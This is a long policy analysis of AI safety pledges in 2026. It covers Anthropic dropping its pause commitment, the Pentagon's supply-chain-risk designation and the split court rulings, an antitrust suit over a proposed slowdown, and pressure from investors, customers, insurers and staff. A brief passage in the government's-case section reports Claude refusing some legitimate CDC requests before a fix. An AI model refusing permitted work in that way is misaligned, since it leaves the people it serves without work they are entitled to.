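The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it isn't a neutral observer. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalizes this approach. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need to an open model, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. The objection has some force for ordinary business uses but less for catastrophic misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the controls out.

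These doubts apply more to the grades than to the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' own documents. In Anthropic's case, the finding is clearly correct.

### Rivalry or political threat

Anthropic's rewrite came during a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use. Some coverage connected the two, including Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, which put the Pentagon's threats in its headline. If the dispute had led to the rewrite, Anthropic would resemble the banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and the political explanation would apply.

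There is more evidence against the idea that the Pentagon dispute led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause training than for it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, starting well before the dispute came to a head. More importantly, the Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use the company's models, and Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The promise to pause training didn't prevent the military from using existing models.

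The cost explanation fits much better. Anthropic kept the name of its policy and the safeguards it had already paid for, and dropped commitments that would mostly have brought future expense. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND that found the highest level of security against government hackers was "currently not possible".

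The old policy was also getting harder to apply. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, since it required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks were acceptable. But Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that models hadn't crossed the later thresholds, because the consequences of crossing them would have been so damaging. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

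Because of competition, a company could lose a lot by keeping its safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky says some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, at least one company would gain more by breaking a shared promise than by keeping it, so even an industry-wide promise might not hold without enforcement.

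This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and being forced by rivals sounds better than wanting the revenue. The two reasons largely overlap, because a company that pauses loses business to its rivals, and with it the money and influence that Anthropic says it needs for safety research. An outsider can't tell which of these losses mattered more to the people who made the decision.

Politics did play a part, though not through threats. Anthropic blames "an anti-regulatory political climate" along with uncertain test results and requirements that it couldn't meet alone. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the later thresholds, governments would be ready to impose similar safeguards on everyone, which would have removed the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because officials were unlikely to make its rivals pause too, while the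 banks left their alliance for fear of being punished if they stayed.

The explanation that the pledges were empty fits one part of Anthropic's old policy, the commitment to pause. Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would ever make a leading AI company pause for long on its own, and if he is right, Anthropic was never going to keep that commitment. Other parts did change what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits the RSP with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed cooperation from teams with other priorities. He helped design these policies, so he has some reason to think well of them. But he also writes that he isn't sure this work was worth the effort and that the policy's effect on security was mixed, which makes his account more believable.

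### Support for a slower pace

If companies dropped their pause commitments mainly because of rivalry, they should become more willing to slow down when their rivals do too. Something like this happened on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies needed to pace the development of their most powerful models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic's main US competitors responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace development of the most powerful models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

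Earlier in the year, Amodei and Hassabis had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Their support for a joint slowdown is consistent with that view. Musk's support is more surprising because he had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

But the chief executives also had a political reason to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and preventing a law is an old motive for making a pledge. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was more suspicious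 and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were either a bid to have regulation written in their favor or an election-season trick.

None of the four men set a date, a threshold or a limit on training, so by the standards of the earlier pledges these were published statements, the weakest kind. Amodei also set a condition, writing that US companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over developers in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If that lead were six months, a slowdown of a year would put Chinese developers six months ahead. This is Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, applied to countries instead of companies. Even an agreement among US companies would have to survive an antitrust lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed against them within a week.

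Altman was more concrete in an interview released the same day. According to Berkowitz, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale can be costly because it delays a chance to raise money, but it doesn't hold back any model or lose customers to a rival. Companies also postpone share sales for commercial reasons. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop work on a dangerous model while its rivals carried on, which is what a pause commitment requires.

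## Government and antitrust pressure on AI companies

In 2026, AI companies came under the same two kinds of pressure as federal contractors and banks. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic's government business unless it gave up two limits on how the military could use its models. Chatbot subscribers also sued four AI developers under antitrust law because their leaders had publicly supported slowing AI down.

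### The Pentagon's demand

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI picks a target and launches the strike by itself. The Pentagon hadn't treated these limits as a security problem and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

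In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. Because of this second concern, a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy Anthropic. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI model could combine it into profiles of millions of people.

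Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened two penalties that are hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers that could let an enemy tamper with military systems. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

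The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued on March 9 (Beck 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It had to file in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

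### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law |
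| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |

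The wording of the two laws accounts for much of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. On that reading, a company that trains restrictions into its model manipulates it, however good its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought neighboring words such as "sabotage" limited the law to deliberate subversion through deception, and that it didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

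The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the difference between the two laws doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin relied on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in its memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had worked under the limits for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

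Both courts may be partly right. If the Pentagon would have spared a company that refused quietly, and also one that criticized it but signed, then it would not have acted without both the refusal and the criticism. Lin was also reviewing much harsher measures. A department can easily explain why it avoids a product it doesn't trust, but a ban on all commercial activity with the supplier is hard to see as anything but punishment.

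On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but a forecast would also need to count the times it declined. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lin's ruling against the wider measures remained in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court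 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that once an operation relies on a model, officers need to know that it will do what they ask. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped it more than once from performing tasks for government users. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

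An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

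Officials can't settle such doubts by inspecting the model, because nobody can determine its future behavior from its weights. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reported for the Associated Press that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like hardware. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this opacity creates when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's group, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court.

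There is also a democratic argument for the government's side, since voters can remove the officials who run the military but not Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have barely constrained it, and the real disagreement was over who should set them.

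The evidence for sabotage is much weaker. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and it can't see what military users ask. It also can't enforce its two limits technically, because they exist only in the contract. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training, and can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". That is a fair point about future models, but it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

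Officials didn't behave as if they feared sabotage either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing that "we are very close here". According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. The Pentagon therefore has a strong case for buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not for making contractors cut all their ties to Anthropic.

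### What Anthropic lost and what its rivals accepted

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company prepared these estimates for a lawsuit, on the assumption that no court would intervene. The losses it could document before the March injunction were smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it called the harm "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

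Customers may avoid Anthropic even where no court requires it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that the government's actions and attitude could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected large losses.

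The dispute also brought in some customers. After the Pentagon's decision, Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). App users usually pay far less than large companies, if they pay at all, so these users probably replaced only a little of the revenue at risk.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, hours after Trump and Hegseth had acted against Anthropic. The deal apparently included some protections, because Amodei told his staff that its "safety layer" was "safety theater". Google and xAI faced the same demand as Anthropic, since Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Google had dropped its ban on weapons work a year earlier,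 so it had less to give up. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company joined Anthropic in refusing the demand.

### How this differed from the pressure over diversity

Federal contractors gave in on diversity, while Anthropic kept its two limits under what looks like a larger threat. The biggest diversity settlement was Lockheed Martin's $29.5 million, whereas Anthropic feared losing billions. But a contractor that fought could also have lost access to federal work, which makes up most of the business of a company like Lockheed Martin.

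Anthropic depended much less on the government as a direct customer, which is why Hegseth's attempt to bar military suppliers from dealing with it mattered so much. Suppose an AI company gets 5% of its revenue from federal agencies and another 40% from businesses that also supply the military (the figures are invented). Losing its federal contracts would cost it 5%, but a ban on any dealings with military suppliers would put 45% at risk. Lin struck down that wider ban, and the D.C. Circuit's decision did not restore it.

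The promises also differed in how easily a company could compromise on them. Trump's 2025 order did not define the diversity programs it targeted, so a contractor could change a name, drop a bonus target and keep the rest. Anthropic's two limits were either in the contract or not, and by late February the whole industry was watching, so the company could not give them up quietly. It had already compromised where it could by giving up most of its other restrictions.

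Going to court was also a better option for Anthropic than for a contractor accused of fraud over its diversity programs. Such a contractor had to defend years of hiring and promotion decisions, possibly against its own former managers, and could owe triple damages if it lost. Anthropic had no comparable past conduct to defend. It was challenging an official act, and the officials had published their hostility to the company on social media.

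Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a promise even when the government threatens it and a rival is ready to take the business. In the earlier model, both pL and D had risen. One likely reason Anthropic held firm is conviction, which the model leaves out. The company said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But this is one company, its leaders had unusually public views on the subject, and its shares weren't yet publicly traded. Apart from the government's reaction, the limits were also easy to keep, because they required no new safeguards and didn't delay any model. A company that will defend such a promise in court may still drop a pause commitment, as Anthropic did the same week.

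The September ruling may also affect the safeguards in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological or chemical weapons, and the D.C. Circuit listed this among the restrictions built into the model. On the majority's reading, a safeguard that stops a model from doing what the Pentagon wants could count as manipulation even if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The Pentagon has little reason to attack most of these safeguards, but Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Contractors may also become more careful about publicizing such disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The public would then be less likely to hear when a company gives way.

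### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

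The theory resembles the one Texas used against the three big asset managers, but the product is AI instead of coal, and a slowdown would make subscribers wait longer for better models.

| | Texas and other states against the asset managers | Subscribers against the AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an agreement | Membership in climate groups and parallel public commitments | Public statements of support for a slowdown |
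| Who controls output | Coal companies in which the defendants own shares | The defendants themselves |
| Restriction | Pressure to disclose climate risks and cut emissions | No date, threshold or limit on training |
| Effect on the market | Coal output fell and prices rose | None yet, if nobody has slowed down |

The subscribers' case looks weaker on most of these points. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. The four chief executives who endorsed the same idea within nine hours may have coordinated, or three of them may have been responding to the first. They signed nothing, whereas the asset managers had joined organizations with written commitments. The Supreme Court has also held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for laws that restrict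 competition, which should protect the executives to the extent that they were calling for regulation.

The subscribers have an easier task than Texas on one point. Texas has to show that investors' influence led coal companies to mine less. AI developers decide for themselves when to train and release a model, so a real agreement among them to wait would restrict output directly. Such an agreement might be illegal even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Anthropic and its rivals could therefore be in more legal danger if they carried out a joint slowdown than they are for having talked about one.

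### The debate over a waiver

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks on safety. Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some kinds of safety work need legal protection more than others. Developers can share a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon without reducing their output. They would have much more reason to want protection if they agreed to release nothing above a certain capability until 2028, because that agreement would reduce what they produce.

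The risk matters most for pause commitments. The AI developer in the earlier model kept its promise only if its rivals made the same one, which gave it a V of 11. Suppose that making the promise jointly also carries a 10% chance of an antitrust penalty of 200:

V = 11 − (0.10 × 200) = −9

Under the joint promise, companies no longer lose business to rivals, but they face a legal risk large enough to make the promise fail. With these figures, any chance of legal harm above 5.5% would be enough. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance faced the same problem.

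In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Critics usually object that companies use exemptions to protect agreements that have little to do with the exemption's stated purpose. This is a serious concern in AI because the industry has so few leading developers, and they could call almost any delay a safety measure.

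Guidance would help companies that fear the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission by telling them which agreements the agencies don't intend to challenge. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue for three times their losses. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, where the legal risk is already low. For a joint pause, companies would want an exemption from Congress or a law requiring all of them to stop, since companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with one another.

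## Who wants AI safety pledges kept

The argument that AI safety pledges lack a constituency was easier to make when Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known AI developers, were both private companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. But new shareholders will help preserve a pledge only if they want it kept and can penalize the company for dropping it.

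### Anthropic's shareholders and its trust

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors bought even though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this structure could lead some investors to discount the stock. The demand doesn't show that investors approved of Anthropic's safety commitments, because they may have expected the commitments to cost very little.

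Anthropic gave them some reason to expect that. It did warn in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also read the filing as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have little reason to complain if Anthropic declined to pause alone.

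Shareholders who wanted a pause would struggle to win a vote for one. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the general vote. A single Class F share, owned by the seven co-founders through a company, carries the other 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

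Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote either. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so they have an obvious interest in Anthropic buying more. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that their supply contracts give them rights that their shares don't, although nothing shows that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

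Those contracts make a pause more expensive. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year from October 2026. That is about $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than the $16.8 billion of revenue it earned in the third quarter, and Anthropic would still owe this money during a pause. The listing also added many people who would lose money from a pause, but Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to pay such bills for about 20 months.

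Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to represent interests other than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board through a share with no economic rights. But the trust alone controls only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. As Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects those three directors directly, and the other shareholders, in effect the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

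Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions. If they disagree with the directors, they have to go to the effort of replacing them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust existed when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and didn't prevent the change.

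Shareholders have one legal tool, a lawsuit against the directors for failing to balance profit and purpose, and Anthropic's listing made it much easier to use. Under Delaware law, investors in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue, which would have been nearly $30 billion of stock at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. But a lawsuit over a dropped pledge would be hard to win, because courts defer to informed directors with no personal interest in a decision unless no sensible person could have approved it.

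### OpenAI and the listed technology companies

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so it can't quietly drop them as it could a voluntary policy.

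However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should reduce that temptation for him. Sam Altman or someone he designates still makes the routine decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release.

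OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 without settling on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models and filed to go public within two weeks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

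Altman had cited safety work as the reason OpenAI would not list in 2026. By December OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Weak demand is a good reason to delay a share sale, regardless of the safety work.

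Shareholders of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have seldom asked about catastrophic risk, though these companies have been public for years. The AI proposals that came to a vote there in 2025 were mostly about training data, advertising and human rights, and none passed. In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that Norway's fund supported them. Their request was on a similar subject to Anthropic's limits on military use, but they asked only for an explanation.

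Alphabet's founders control just over half of its votes, so no proposal they oppose can pass. The published percentages therefore understate what other investors want. If the founders hold 51% and vote no, a proposal with 20% support has won about 41% of the remaining votes:

0.20 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.41

Mark Zuckerberg has even firmer control of Meta. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their shareholder votes are a better test of investors' views, but most investors vote with the board, as they did on anti-DEI proposals. Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026) describes the defeat of a proposal about AI's effect on workers' well-being, and the same habit may have contributed to that result.

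Shareholder proposals did fairly well in 2026, with average support of 27.9% across all subjects (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). But investors voted on 47% fewer environmental and social proposals than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data*, 2026), so AI safety campaigners are starting out as this kind of activism shrinks.

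In the newest AI proposals, investors ask whether spending on AI is paying off. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes such proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) points to about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and free cash flow of minus $42 billion over the past year. Investors like these could slow AI by accident, since a company that builds fewer data centers trains smaller models. But they have no reason to want a finished model held back, because that would delay the revenue they are asking about.

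Share prices can't yet show whether investors would punish a company for dropping an AI pledge. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nine months before it listed, so it had no public share price at the time. Google removed its ban on weapons work on the day Alphabet published quarterly results in February 2025, and the shares fell about 7% the next day. Investors were unhappy about cloud revenue and spending plans, and an event study couldn't separate their reaction to the results from any reaction to the removal of the ban.

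### Customers and insurers

After the September statements by Dario Amodei and his rivals, some startups that buy their companies' models were alarmed by the idea of a slower pace, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Their alarm makes sense because a startup that builds its product on Claude can improve that product whenever Anthropic releases a better model, and a slowdown would delay those improvements.

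Customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt their work. When Anthropic released new models in September, it advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, warned users that its safeguards might stop legitimate tasks.

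A developer can interrupt users less often without weakening protection. If a filter blocks 100 biology questions a day and 95 of them are harmless, the developer can cut blocks by 85% by allowing 85 of the harmless questions, and still block all five dangerous ones. It could also reach 85% by allowing some of the dangerous ones. Customers with harmless questions see the same improvement either way, so they reward convenience without being able to check whether safety got worse.

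Business customers matter most because they provide most of the revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's business customers complained mainly about price. Ramp's clients aren't a perfect sample of American business, and Anthropic might have grown even faster with the commitment in place, but there is no sign of a customer backlash over dropping it.

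Consumers reacted more visibly to the Pentagon dispute, when Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads. This is the best evidence of customer support for any AI pledge, but the app is free to download, and a download doesn't show that the person kept using it. People were also responding to a dispute over surveillance and weapons, which is much easier to follow than a change to the conditions for pausing. The surge came within about a week of Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, so any annoyance over that was too small to stop it.

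Large buyers often ask suppliers for evidence of reliability and data security. Few have a commercial reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger build a biological weapon, since the harm would probably fall on somebody else. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Such protection would shield customers from Anthropic's legal troubles, and might even discourage the company from defending another pledge.

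Insurers look like more natural allies, because they pay when things go wrong and can charge careless companies more. But Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That limits how much an insurer gains from safety. Take a disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance that would do $1 trillion of harm, under a policy that pays out at most $1 billion (the figures are invented). A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to society:

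0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

To the insurer it is worth only $500,000:

0.0005 × $1 billion = $500,000

An insurer in that position might offer a small discount for the safeguard, but not one large enough to pay for holding back a profitable model.

### Employees

AI researchers are scarce, well paid and able to move to a rival, so their threats to leave have more influence than those of most workers. They also know things about the models that outsiders don't, and journalists listen to those who resign.

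The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's old safety policy, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes how the fears spread well beyond the industry that week. Within days, Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. The resignation may have prompted it, but he could already have been writing it, and the approaching midterm elections gave him another reason to publish.

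David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, but he said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated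 Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, but it also has a stake in what an evaluator hears. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. The three researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

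The day before the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Resigning puts pressure on a company, but it also removes an employee who could object later. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would quit over a dropped pledge, and 80 of them left now on Bengio's advice, at most 20 would remain to quit over the next one. Mass departures would help if the company changed course to stop them or couldn't replace the people who left. Otherwise, the company would have a staff that objects less.

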